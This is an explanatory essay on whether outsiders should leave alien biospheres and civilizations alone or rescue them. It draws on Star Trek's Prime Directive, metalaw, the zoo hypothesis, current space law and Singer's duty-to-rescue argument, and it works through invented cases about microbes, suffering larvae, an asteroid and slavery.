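# Rescue or Non-Interference: What Is Owed to Alien Biospheres and Civilizations

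## What kinds of alien life might be found, and what could be owed to each

The ethics of alien life concerns how a powerful agent, human or otherwise, ought to treat life it finds on another world. The agent could leave the life alone, protect it from outside threats, relieve suffering within it, or change it into something else. Science fiction writers took up the subject long before academic philosophers did. *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life* (Persson, 2012) traces the philosophical discussion back only to a 1972 paper.

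Most of the debate is between two positions. One side favours a non-interference rule, which forbids outsiders to intervene in alien life, to make themselves known, or both. The Prime Directive of *Star Trek* is the famous example. Supporters point to a community's claim to settle its own affairs and to how little outsiders understand of what they would be changing. People on the other side would help where they can. They would save a village on Earth from a flood if it took little sacrifice, and they see no reason to treat a village on another planet differently. Some go much further and would send what the philosopher David Pearce calls cosmic rescue missions, expeditions to relieve suffering on other worlds.

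Persson finds reasons both for and against contact in the history of isolated peoples on Earth. Sudden exposure to industrial society has often been disastrous for them. But industrial society also has medicine, and it seems unfair to keep that from people who could use it.

*Essays in space ethics* examines directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life from Earth. It lists, among the main objections, that seeding might interfere with life already there and that it might spread suffering if sentient beings later evolve. One person can easily have both concerns, and both count against seeding. They conflict when outsiders arrive at a world where animals are already suffering, because the concern about interference is then a reason to stay out and the concern about suffering is a reason to intervene.

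### The state of the search in October 2026

All of this is still hypothetical, because no one has confirmed alien life. That was the conclusion of Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026), published on 1 September, and Central Florida Public Media's *Search and confirm* (2026), an overview from 7 October, reports nothing that changes it. Astronomers are searching in three ways. Some study starlight that has passed through the atmospheres of exoplanets (planets of other stars) for gases that living things might produce. Others look for physical traces of life on nearby bodies such as Mars, and a third group scans the sky for signs of alien technology. NASA has confirmed more than 6,000 exoplanets, and on 30 August it launched the Roman space telescope, which should find tens of thousands more. Bill Diamond, who heads the SETI Institute,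 a non-profit research organisation, says that about 30% of planetary systems are potentially habitable, which would mean tens of billions of candidates in the Milky Way. But a habitable planet may have no life on it, and the James Webb telescope, which already examines exoplanet atmospheres, has found no "smoking gun" for life.

The two most prominent recent claims date from 2025. In April, astronomers reported possible traces of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas on K2-18b, a planet 124 light-years away, as a hint of biological activity. In August, Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025) rejected that claim in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*. In September, NASA announced that a sample from a Martian rock nicknamed Cheyava Falls preserves a potential biosignature, a feature that either life or chemistry alone might explain. Inyama (2026) writes in *A Mars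 rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that organic molecules on Mars could likewise come from life or ordinary chemistry, and that only samples brought back to Earth can settle which.

Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, asked 1,270 astrobiologists about the claims for the planet K2-18b and the Martian rock Cheyava Falls, each within two weeks of its announcement. Of the 496 who answered about K2-18b, 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life there and 65.3% disagreed. Of the 424 who answered about Cheyava Falls, 15.1% agreed and 44.6% disagreed. Vickers and colleagues also convert the answers into average degrees of belief, 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for Cheyava Falls. These averages are hard to take literally because they count a neutral answer as a belief of 50%, and some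 people answer neutral because they would rather not speculate. Neutral answers account for about half of the Cheyava Falls average.

Astrobiologists are much more hopeful about life existing somewhere. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86.6% of those surveyed in 2024 thought at least basic life likely to exist beyond Earth. The figure fell to 67.4% for organisms significantly larger and more complex than bacteria, and to 58.2% for beings with cognitive abilities at least equal to those of humans. Even for basic life, the survey team claim only moderate confidence, because agreement among experts is weaker evidence when nobody has direct evidence. One reviewer thought "moderate" too generous.

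Many scientists expect the first discovery of alien life, if one comes, to be of microbes. Space agencies have rules against contaminating other worlds, but Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, pointed out in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* that there was no guidance on what to do after finding microbes there.

### Terms, and two distinctions

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, even if it has no language and cannot reflect on what it feels. A biosphere is all the living things on one world together with the environment they share.

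Intervention is an act by outsiders meant to change what happens to the life of a world. If a probe accidentally carries bacteria into an alien ocean and wrecks it, the probe's builders have done harm but have not intervened. Contact is any event by which the beings of a world learn that outsiders exist. Outsiders who secretly cure a plague intervene without contact, and a stray radio signal can make contact without anyone intending to change anything. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) uses "contact" more loosely, for any way that aliens have an impact on humanity, and by that definition a secret cure would be contact too. The narrower sense is more useful for judging non-interference rules, because part of the case for such rules is what the discovery of outsiders might do to a society, and that worry does not apply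 to an act that nobody notices.

Much of the dispute also depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Steering an asteroid into an inhabited planet does harm, while ignoring one already on its way allows it. Most people judge the first far more severely, even though the same people die. If they are right, that favors non-interference, since outsiders who stay away do no harm, whereas those who intervene are responsible for any damage they cause. Consequentialism, which *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025) defines as judging actions by their consequences, gives the difference no weight of its own. In its plain form, it treats ignoring the asteroid as just as wrong as steering it, other things being equal. Some acts are also hard to classify. If outsiders have been curing a plague for a century and then stop, it isn't obvious whether they are doing harm or allowing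 it.

Duties also differ in whether anything can outweigh them. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a real duty, but it gives way when a neighbour needs driving to hospital. An absolute duty never gives way; some philosophers hold that one must never torture an innocent person, whatever depends on it. A non-interference rule could be of either sort. If other duties can outweigh it, outsiders need a good reason to interfere, but if it is absolute, they must stand by during any catastrophe. A duty to rescue is likewise more plausible if it can give way when rescue would require great sacrifice or when the people in danger refuse help. These points hold whatever one thinks about doing and allowing harm, since a person can think doing harm is worse than allowing it and still accept doing a small harm to prevent an enormous one.

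### Who counts morally

Something has moral status if others must consider it for its own sake. Persson takes four accounts of what has moral status, all of which philosophers developed for life on Earth, and applies them to life elsewhere.

The most restrictive view of moral status began as the claim that only humans count. Its defenders have appealed to religion, to a special property such as reason or language, or to reciprocity, the idea that ethics is an arrangement among members of a society who can deal with one another. If reason earns moral status, then an alien that can reason has it, and the view becomes the claim that only persons count, whatever their species. A defender who changes the criterion to keep the alien out has, in Persson's opinion, decided whom to exclude first and looked for the argument afterwards. Persson also raises the possibility that aliens might reason so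 much better than humans that humans would be to them roughly what animals now are to humans. A defender could answer that anyone above a certain threshold counts fully, but would then need to explain why the threshold falls just below the human level. Two societies may also be too different to have any dealings, and if ethics rests on reciprocity, neither would owe the other anything.

Persson thinks that all sentient beings count and that nothing else does. He argues that ethics is about acts that affect others in ways that matter to them, and that things can matter only to a sentient being, meaning one with a point of view from which things go well or badly. On this view, an alien's origin and biology are irrelevant, so even a sentient cloud would count. An alien of modest intelligence would count too. Peter Singer raises this issue in Nautilus' *Do aliens have inalienable rights?*, where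 he asks whether obligations to extraterrestrials would depend on how clever they are. Equal consideration does not mean equal treatment, however. Persson says it would be wrong to move a badger into a city apartment, because it is not in her interest to live there.

The argument's weak point is its first premise, that ethics is only about what matters to those affected. Someone who believes a tree can be wronged will deny this, and Persson supports it mainly by saying that people now tend to understand ethics this way.

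Biocentrists hold that every living thing, including trees and microbes, counts morally because it pursues goals by feeding, repairing itself and reproducing. Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, also concludes that living creatures have value in themselves, on Earth and elsewhere. Persson replies that a thing can move in a direction without caring where it ends up. His practical objection is that biocentrism would make it wrong to eat, treat an infection or wash one's hands. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell accepts that people cannot live by the principle but keeps it anyway. Persson rejects this, arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The practical objection seems weaker away from Earth, however, because humans have to kill terrestrial microbes to stay alive but would give up almost nothing by leaving the microbes of a distant ocean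 alone.

Ecocentrists extend moral status to species and whole ecosystems. Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, explain that this includes the non-living parts of an ecosystem, and that some ecocentrists would put the ecosystem first when its interests conflict with those of the animals in it. They give the example of releasing predators into a habitat so that fear changes how the prey behave. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan called this ranking "environmental fascism". Persson cannot see how anything could matter to a species. He also shows that ecocentrists would differ widely over alien life. Some would protect even lifeless planets. Others follow the land ethic, which bases moral concern on kinship among the living things of Earth, so they would have to exclude alien life unless it shared an ancestor with life here. *Greening the universe*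 defends ecocentrism for space, partly on the ground that every instance of life and evolution is extraordinary, and more cautiously as a starting point for people who cannot yet know what the far future will show to be valuable.

Even if microbes have no moral status, it may still be wrong to destroy them. Persson compares them to an inherited antique vase. The vase has no interests, but its owner values it for itself and not just for holding flowers, and other people have a reason to be careful with it because she matters. Alien microbes could be valuable to sentient beings in the same way, and more so than microbes on Earth, since they would be rare and perhaps entirely new. Persson thinks this is enough to explain why it makes sense to kill Earth bacteria on a spacecraft bound for Mars. But this protection lasts only as long as somebody cares about the microbes, and a stronger interest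 could override it.

### Four cases

Four invented cases separate questions that any real discovery would probably mix together.

In the microbe case, outsiders find an ocean that holds only microbes. Mars may be the closest real counterpart, since The Conversation's *Do no harm to life on Mars?* describes any life there as almost certainly microbial. The case isolates the question of whether life that feels nothing can have any claim on those who find it.

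In the larvae case, the world has no persons, only animals that can feel, including their young. Each pair has 10,000 young, of which two on average live to breed. The rest starve, are eaten or die in some other way. The case isolates the question of whether outsiders have a reason to intervene when the animals cannot ask for help and nobody is inflicting their suffering.

In the asteroid case, an asteroid will destroy a farming society of ten million people in 50 years. The farmers have no way to see it coming, but outsiders could deflect it without anyone on the planet ever finding out. The farmers matter morally on almost every view, so the case tests whether intervention is objectionable in itself, even when it involves no contact and saves everyone.

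In the slavery case, a society with its own science enslaves a tenth of its members. Someone is to blame for the harm, and the victims belong to the community whose independence a non-interference rule would protect. The case isolates the question of whether a society's claim to run its own affairs covers what it does to members who never consented.

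## Rules of non-interference and the reasons given for them

An absolute non-interference rule requires doing nothing in both the asteroid case and the slavery case. Many people would accept that in one case but not the other, so it helps to look at such rules in detail. They differ in whom they protect, what they forbid and how strict they are, and their defenders give quite different reasons for them.

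### The Prime Directive

*Star Trek*'s Prime Directive binds the officers of Starfleet, the exploring service of a union of planets called the Federation. The phrase is older than the series and first meant something close to a duty to rescue. According to Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive*, Jack Williamson introduced it to science fiction in a 1947 story about robots that prioritize protecting people from harm.

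The text of Starfleet's rule first appeared on screen in 2021, in an episode of *Star Trek: Prodigy*. One part covers civilizations below a certain level of technological or social development. Crews may not identify themselves to these civilizations, mention space or other worlds, or interfere with their social, cultural or technological development. Another part covers civilizations that have reached that level or have already learned about outsiders. Crews may deal with them after studying their laws and customs, but still may not interfere with their social development.

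The usual threshold for contact is warp drive, Star Trek's faster-than-light travel. The practical reason is that a society that can reach other stars will soon meet its neighbours whatever Starfleet does. But having warp drive is poor evidence that a society can cope with contact or wants it. In the episode "First Contact", the leader of a society on the verge of warp travel asks the visitors to leave and delays the warp programme because he thinks his people are not ready.

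The on-screen text protects civilizations, so it does not apply to the microbe case or the larvae case. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012) quotes a different, longer wording that forbids interference with the "normal and healthy development of alien life and culture". That could cover animals and perhaps even microbes. This version also requires crews to follow the rule even if they lose their ship and their lives, unless they are correcting an earlier violation or an accidental contamination.

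Both versions restrict contact and gifts of technology, but neither mentions rescue. Whether deflecting an asteroid interferes with a society's development is open to interpretation, and Starfleet's captains read the rule loosely. In "Among the Lotus Eaters", Captain Pike has a radioactive asteroid removed from the surface of an inhabited planet. His science officer, Spock, objects that this breaks the rule. Spock gives in when Pike answers that the asteroid has been stunting the local civilization and that removing it only sets things right, an argument that would permit almost any rescue.

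It is just as unclear how strict the rule is. Decker (2015), in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?*, points out that its duties are all negative, so a captain learns only what not to do. A captain who may make exceptions needs criteria for them, and the rule has none. Decker suggests that senior officers might judge each conflict by what would do the most good, while junior officers treat the rule as absolute because they lack the experience to judge well. He admits that this is a double standard. In *The Prime Directive*, Browne's (2002) short story about ethics for *Philosophy Now*, a cadet enters a Starfleet lounge where cadets and admirals mix as equals. Under Decker's scheme, they would follow different versions of the rule.

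The scheme also relies on rank being a good sign of judgement, and starship captains are far from anyone who could check theirs. On screen, captains repeatedly break the directive and seldom face consequences. In practice, it works as a strong presumption rather than the absolute rule officers swear to uphold.

### Three episodes

In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data, an android officer, picks up a radio signal from Sarjenka, a girl whose people do not know that anyone lives beyond their planet. The two talk for weeks. When she reports more and more earthquakes, Data realises that her planet is breaking up. Captain Picard orders him to stop talking to her, but relents when she calls for help as volcanoes threaten her home. The crew stabilise the planet, and the ship's doctor erases the girl's memory of them.

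It is hard to see what her last call changed, because the planet was already in danger. If the call counted as consent, one child consented for a whole world. More likely, it only made the deaths harder for Picard to ignore. The farmers in the asteroid case cannot call anyone, but their deaths would be just as bad.

In "Homeward" (1994), Boraal II is losing its atmosphere, and Nikolai Rozhenko, an anthropologist posted there, wants to save one village. Picard refuses, partly because he thinks outsiders should not choose one group to live while the rest die. Nikolai then secretly moves the villagers into the ship's holodeck, a room that simulates other places, and lets them think they are still at home while the ship takes them to a new planet. Everyone left on Boraal II dies. One villager, Vorin, finds his way out of the simulation and kills himself because he cannot bear what he learns.

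Picard's objection is not a good one, because refusing to choose would not give the other Boraalans a better chance and would only add the villagers to the dead. If a choice of survivors is unfair, the remedy is to choose more fairly. Vorin's death is a real loss and shows that contact can be dangerous even when the rescuers are careful, but without the rescue he and all his neighbours would have died. Nikolai tells Picard, "I refuse to be bound by an abstraction", which Keith DeCandido (2013), in his *Star Trek* rewatch, thought was the central point. By then, Starfleet had let 60 species die out rather than interfere.

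"Dear Doctor" (2002) takes place before the directive exists. The Valakians beg a human ship for help with a disease that threatens more than 50 million lives. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds that the disease is genetic and will wipe them out within 200 years. The Valakians share their planet with the Menk, who are immune, and have been holding them back. Phlox finds a cure but decides that giving it would be wrong, because the Valakians have reached an evolutionary dead end and the Menk are beginning to "awaken". Captain Archer agrees, gives the Valakians medicine that will ease their symptoms for a decade, and leaves. In the original ending, Archer wanted to save the Valakians, but the network asked for a change.

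The Valakians already know about outsiders and have asked for the cure, so two common objections to helping do not apply. The remaining case against helping rests mostly on the idea that nature should take its course.

### What a rule of this kind is for

Picard usually argues from bad consequences. In "Symbiosis" he claims that whenever humans interfere with a less developed civilization, the results are "invariably disastrous". The series illustrates this in "Patterns of Force", where a historian models a planet's government on Nazi Germany, hoping to get the efficiency without the brutality, but the government becomes brutal too. Scriptwriters can make any policy fail, so serious evidence would have to come from the history of contact on Earth. The argument also depends on comparing outcomes. In the asteroid case, ten million people die if no one intervenes, so an attempted rescue could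 hardly leave them worse off. The argument is much stronger in the slavery case, where intervention might start a war that kills more people than it frees.

Self-determination is a different sort of reason, because a community could have a right to settle its own affairs even when it settles them badly. John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer defended versions of this argument for nations on Earth. The argument is strongest when a community has made a decision that others can respect. The farmers never chose to be hit by an asteroid, and the animals in the larvae case have no institutions for making choices. The slavery case is difficult for the argument because only the rulers have made a choice.

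A non-interference rule can also exist for the sake of the people who have to follow it. Some writers trace the Prime Directive to the Vietnam War, or to the hope of a civilization that had outgrown colonialism. Powerful visitors can easily mistake their own interests for kindness, and they may come to like being needed. In "A Private Little War", Captain Kirk arms one side of a planet's conflict because a rival power has armed the other, and the result is an arms race. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust themselves when they have something to gain. This is a much weaker reason not to deflect an asteroid in secret, which brings them neither territory nor gratitude. Standing by may corrupt people too, as when an officer watches one species after another die and only writes a report each time.

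### The argument from natural development

The remaining reason, and the one Phlox appeals to, is respect for natural development. This is a separate reason only if the course a society or species would take without help deserves respect for its own sake, even when help would make everyone on the planet better off.

"Natural" may mean whatever happens when outsiders stay away. In that sense the asteroid is as natural as the farmers' harvest, and calling both natural gives no reason to favor the asteroid over the harvest. The word can also mean growth toward a proper end, as when a doctor says that a child is developing normally. An outsider could then do wrong by cutting the growth short. But evolution has no goal. Mutation and selection produced the Valakians and may now wipe them out, but these processes follow no plan that a cure could spoil. Phlox talks as if the future of the two species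 had been decided in advance.

Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, makes a similar argument more heatedly. He regards the "natural course" of things as a noble name for "cruel, indifferent and unconscious processes", and he compares Phlox's decision to refusing to interfere with cystic fibrosis. He argues that the directive rests on the naturalistic fallacy, by which he means treating something as good because it is natural.

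Defending Phlox on the grounds that the Menk could do better with the Valakians gone would appeal to the Menk's interests rather than to nature's course. It would also be a poor argument for letting millions die, since Archer could have asked the Valakians to treat the Menk better in return for the cure.

Specifying that the development must be "normal and healthy" does not help either. Centauri Dreams doubts that visitors could tell what is normal for an alien civilization without studying it at length. The anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, quoted in Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), attacked the belief that a culture is perfect because it took thousands of years to evolve, saying that cultures change all the time. Pike even treated an asteroid, a natural object, as an obstacle to a planet's proper growth.

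The best defence of natural development is that it is valuable for a society's achievements to be its own, which doesn't require nature to have a purpose. Finished mathematics, laws and music from outside might crowd out those a people work out for themselves. Once they have the answers, nobody can find out what they would have come up with. Decker cites the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that technology shapes how a whole civilization sees its resources, its environment and itself. If he was even partly right, giving a civilization machines would change how it sees all of these, as well as how it does its work.

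This is a serious reason to stay hidden and withhold technology, but it is not a reason to let the asteroid hit. The farmers can't invent anything if the impact kills them, and deflecting the asteroid in secret would leave them every choice they had before.

A defender of non-interference could reply that rescue seldom happens only once. Outsiders who deflect the asteroid will later face a plague and then a drought, and after a few thousand years of secret help the planet's history would be partly their work. In the *Star Trek* episode "Whistlespeak", visitors keep a people alive with weather machines disguised as mountains. Most of the machines break down, and by then the people have built a religion around them and are preparing a human sacrifice to bring rain. The worry seems right about routine help, and it supports keeping rescue for disasters that would destroy a society altogether.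 That is much less help than Dvorsky wants to give. He would have the Federation keep trying to raise up less advanced societies until it finds a method that works, and he pays little attention to the societies that would undergo the failed attempts.

### Metalaw

Starfleet wrote the Prime Directive for its own officers, but some lawyers have tried to write rules that both humans and aliens could accept. In 1956 Andrew Haley coined "metalaw" for a system of law covering all relations with alien intelligences. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) calls him the world's first space lawyer. *Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025), a history that has not been peer reviewed, ties metalaw to the Cold War dispute over how to regulate space. Haley was an expert on radio law and had a leading part in the international allocation of radio frequencies in space.

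Haley started from the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. But what is good for a human might kill an alien, so he changed the rule to "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them." According to *Xenology*, he also wanted to ban visits to any inhabited area until the two sides had communicated intelligibly and an authority was satisfied that neither would be in danger. In 1958 he wrote that "It is better to destroy Mankind than to violate Metalaw."

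Haley's main rule does not favour staying away, since it requires outsiders to deflect the asteroid if the farmers would want them to. But as Freitas notes, finding out what others want takes some interaction, which may itself do damage. Outsiders can safely guess what the farmers would want, but guessing does not help in the slavery case, because the slaves and their masters want opposite things and the rule's "they" covers both.

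George Robinson, of McGill University's Institute of Air and Space Law, asked who decides what is "injurious or hurtful" to another being. Humans would use human standards, but letting the aliens decide would cost humans some of their rights as a party to the relationship. Robinson thought laws of nature that everyone could understand might offer a compromise, and he took from Haley the principle that nobody should unilaterally disrupt the ecosystem of an alien sentient being. This is close to a non-interference rule again, and it leaves his question open because somebody still has to decide what counts as disruption. S. W. Greenwood objected to Haley's rule more bluntly, pointing out that an alien might want the visitor's vehicle, equipment and crew.

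In *Metalaw*, Bohlander also finds a logical problem with Haley's rule. If each side must treat the other as the other wishes, neither may insist on its own wishes, and the two commands cancel out where those wishes clash. He adapts an example from the lawyer Patricia Sterns, in which humans are allied with aliens who enslave and eat the enemies they defeat. Under the rule, the humans should join in because their allies expect it, but the aliens should excuse them because humans find it abhorrent. Only a compromise could settle the matter, and Haley's rule gives no guidance on making one.

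The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan went into more detail. In 1970 he published eleven principles, in descending order of importance:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule when obeying would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have in principle equal rights and value.
4. Each has the right of self-determination.
5. Each must avoid acts that harm another.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
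7. Each may defend itself against another's harmful acts.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. The parties must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another species is a basic ethical principle but not a legal one.

Under the last principle, outsiders who merely watch the asteroid strike have broken no law, though Fasan would say they had acted badly. Vakoch, in *Metalaw as a Foundation for Active SETI*, thinks the principle applies to humanity too. He suggests that even a young civilization could help a much older one by describing what it is like to be young and vulnerable.

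Fasan ranks preservation above development, which counts against Phlox's decision, since the survival of the Valakians would come before the awakening of the Menk. But Fasan's principles treat each species as a unit, so they don't protect the slaves in the slavery case from their masters. Bohlander says that human rights law has been conspicuously absent from the study of metalaw. The principles don't protect microbes or animals either, because they cover only intelligent species. *Metalaw and the Intrinsic Value of Extraterrestrial Organisms* considers a possible wider framework and connects it with how people ought to treat other species on Earth.

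Fasan based his principles on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which permits an act only if the principle behind it could hold as a law for everyone. A murderer fails the test because a general permission to murder would lead to his own death. Bohlander thinks this is a poor foundation. Kant refused to treat his imperative as a basis for the Golden Rule. In a 1797 essay, Kant also argued that one must tell a murderer the truth about where his intended victim is. Bohlander finds this grotesque as practical ethics because it sacrifices an innocent person to keep a principle pure.

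The same complaint applies to an absolute Prime Directive, but it is a weaker objection to Fasan's principles. Bohlander suspects that Kant misapplied his own principle in the murderer case, and the duties to keep agreements and repair damage make sense without Kant. A more serious worry is that the principles allow a species to defend itself and to put its own preservation first, with no court to hear disputes. Bohlander fears that a species could combine those two permissions to justify exterminating another.

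Humans also wrote these rules by themselves, as the engineer Giancarlo Genta observes in a passage quoted on Centauri Dreams. Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, adds that the people who wrote them had living, mortal beings in mind, whereas the first aliens humans meet may be intelligent machines. Bohlander concludes that it is too early for a law of the cosmos and that humans should first work out how they ought to act. Although a treaty needs two parties, outsiders can owe something to people who have never heard of them, so the ethical question remains.

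### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested that other civilizations may already be following a non-interference rule toward humans, which would explain why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere even if it is common. On his zoo hypothesis, more advanced civilizations know about Earth, have set it aside as a kind of wildlife sanctuary or zoo, and deliberately stay hidden. The idea is very hard to test, because Earth would look the same to us whether such observers were perfectly hidden or absent. Centauri Dreams reaches a similar conclusion from the Prime Directive. If every civilization followed such a rule, only those at the same level could ever meet, and such pairs would be rare because stars vary so much in age.

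Ball's hypothesis is a conjecture about what aliens do, and even if true, it would not show that they ought to do it. The aliens might stay away because they respect human independence, or because contact would spoil a study they are running. Someone could accept everything Ball proposed and still think that aliens who were watching during the Black Death should have helped.

### The rules in force

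Human law has no rule against interfering with alien civilizations. The closest binding treaty provision is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which obliges states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies in a way that avoids their "harmful contamination" and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The article clearly protects Earth, but it is less clear whether it protects alien microbes, since the treaty does not define harmful contamination. Much of the rest of the article concerns the interests and activities of other states, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about harm to people and their projects. A state could read the article as protecting alien life for its own sake, but the wording does not require that reading.

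The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a more detailed planetary protection policy, which it revised in 2024. The policy is not legally binding, but major space agencies use it as their standard. COSPAR grades missions by destination and activity, so a lander looking for life on Mars must meet stricter limits on bacteria than a spacecraft that only flies past. The policy aims to keep missions from spoiling the scientific study of possible alien life and to protect Earth from whatever they bring back. The risk of a stray Earth bacterium ruining an experiment is reason enough to sterilise the equipment. In the microbe case, the policy would protect the microbes only for as long as scientists wanted to study them undisturbed.

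In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics issued post-detection principles for signals from intelligent aliens. It revised them in 2010, and a task group began another revision in 2022. The 2010 version asks scientists to verify a detection, report it openly, and not reply before consulting a broadly representative international body such as the United Nations. Richard Bilder, a scholar of international law whom Bohlander cites, confirmed in 2020 that no binding legal framework exists for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, though he thought people would largely observe the principles in practice.

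These principles protect good science and give the rest of humanity a say before anyone answers. They restrain contact, as the Prime Directive does, but not for the aliens' sake. Vakoch noticed the same thing in an earlier draft declaration on sending messages, under which their content should reflect concern for "the broad interests and wellbeing of Humanity", with no mention of any benefit to the recipients. Neither the treaty nor COSPAR's policy nor the post-detection principles would require anyone to deflect the farmers' asteroid.

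## The duty to rescue and how far it reaches

People can have moral duties that no law or treaty imposes. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, made the best-known argument that the duty to help strangers reaches much further than most people think. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million.

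### Singer's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief funds, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes they don't need, is far less important.
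4. They therefore ought to give the money, and it is wrong of them not to.

Singer takes the first step for granted and illustrates the second with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a death. If the principle behind this judgement holds everywhere, giving to famine relief is also a duty, and people are wrong to call it generosity.

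"Comparable moral importance" covers more than money. A rescuer is also excused if helping would cause something equally bad, would mean giving up an equally important good, or would be "wrong in itself". Someone who thinks that interfering with an alien society is wrong in itself could therefore accept the whole argument and still leave the asteroid alone. The pond example requires defenders of a non-interference rule to explain what is wrong with interfering, but it does not refute the rule.

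The principle in step 2 is the strong version, which Singer thinks is correct. It seems to require people to keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, and by then they would be nearly as poor as the refugees. He also offers a moderate version, that people ought to prevent something very bad unless they would have to sacrifice something morally significant. He thinks nobody could deny the moderate version, and that even it would change how rich people live.

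Taken literally, though, the moderate version doesn't even require saving the child in the pond. Keeping a promise is morally significant, so a man who had promised to meet a friend for lunch could walk past. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle avoids this problem. Under it, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when one could do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Breaking a lunch date is a slight sacrifice, so the man has to stop. Scanlon also takes into account what a person has already given up in earlier rescues, so the demands do not grow without limit.

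### From the pond to other worlds

Singer later applied his ethics to aliens. In the 2017 Nautilus essay, he describes asking his students whether scientists could kill E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's film, in order to dissect him. They all say no, so they already accept that some beings outside the human species matter. Singer also holds that how bad a pain is depends only on its intensity and duration, not on the species or home planet of the being that feels it.

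It is hard to know whether an alien feels anything. People judge that an animal is in pain partly because its nervous system and behaviour resemble theirs and partly because they share ancestors with it. Aliens may share no ancestor with life on Earth and may have nothing like nerves. The closest comparison Singer finds is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived 600 million years ago. Octopuses solve new problems and learn by watching one another, and he suggests testing aliens' behaviour in similar ways. Where there are reasonable grounds to think a being may suffer, he would give its interests equal consideration "with a discount for uncertainty". He gives no figures, but a natural reading is that if a creature has a one in ten chance of being sentient, its apparent pain counts for a tenth as much as the same pain in a being that certainly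 feels it.

Singer's 2017 essay ends with a wider duty than the one he defended in 1972. If a creature is conscious, he says, people must avoid harming it and, as far as is "a reasonable use of our resources", make its life go as well as possible. The earlier principle only required preventing what is bad, which Singer gave as a reason to find it uncontroversial. That principle would give outsiders no reason to visit a planet of contented aliens, but the 2017 version might, if they could improve the aliens' lives further. The limit on how much people must sacrifice is also vaguer, since he does not say how much would be reasonable.

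*Rescue and Recovery as a Theological Principle, and a Key to Morality* (Rappaport, Corbally and Campa, 2023) starts from the law of the sea instead. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make their ships' captains help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. Captains must also go as fast as possible to people they learn are in distress, so far as can reasonably be expected. They need not do so if it would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. Heidar points out in a presentation that the duty covers every part of the sea and every vessel, including warships. *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on unmanned ships, quotes an older salvage convention that required captains to help everybody in danger at sea, "even though an enemy".

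Rappaport and colleagues would extend this duty into space and to any intelligent, self-aware species in harm's way. They draw partly on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after a priest has walked past. They take its lesson to be that acting is what counts, whoever the victim is. They also argue that self-aware beings are worth saving because they can look back on their lives, regret what they have done and change.

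The duty that Rappaport and colleagues describe covers far fewer beings than Singer's. Both cover the farmers, but the animals in the larvae case are not self-aware, so a captain following an extended Article 98 would not have to stop for them. Singer's principles would at least make wild animal suffering a reason to stop. If deflecting the asteroid would put a crew of five at serious risk, Article 98 would let the captain turn back, and Rappaport and colleagues say that danger to the rescuers may excuse them from the duty. Under Singer's strong version, danger is one sacrifice among others, and five lives at risk are not comparable to ten million certain deaths.

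The law of the sea may also have a basis that does not apply to aliens. According to an argument in The Philosophers' Magazine, sailors must rescue one another because the practice makes all of them safer, so a sailor who refused would be freeloading. The farmers cannot rescue anyone in space, so outsiders gain no safety by rescuing them. If fair exchange were the only basis for the duty, it would cover only those who can return the favour. But captains also have to save passengers who will never go to sea again, and few people think the only reason is that other captains would do the same. The Samaritan expected nothing back either, and his reason for helping the man on the road also applies to the farmers.

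### Distance, ties and other rescuers

Many people accept a duty to save the child in the pond but think that it weakens when the victim is far away. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) sets out the usual question of whether people have a stronger duty to help a stranger who is physically near, all else being equal. Frances Kamm has argued that distance can matter in itself. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she holds that what is close looms larger from a person's own perspective, that morality allows people to act from that perspective, and that those who do so acquire strong duties to the people near them.

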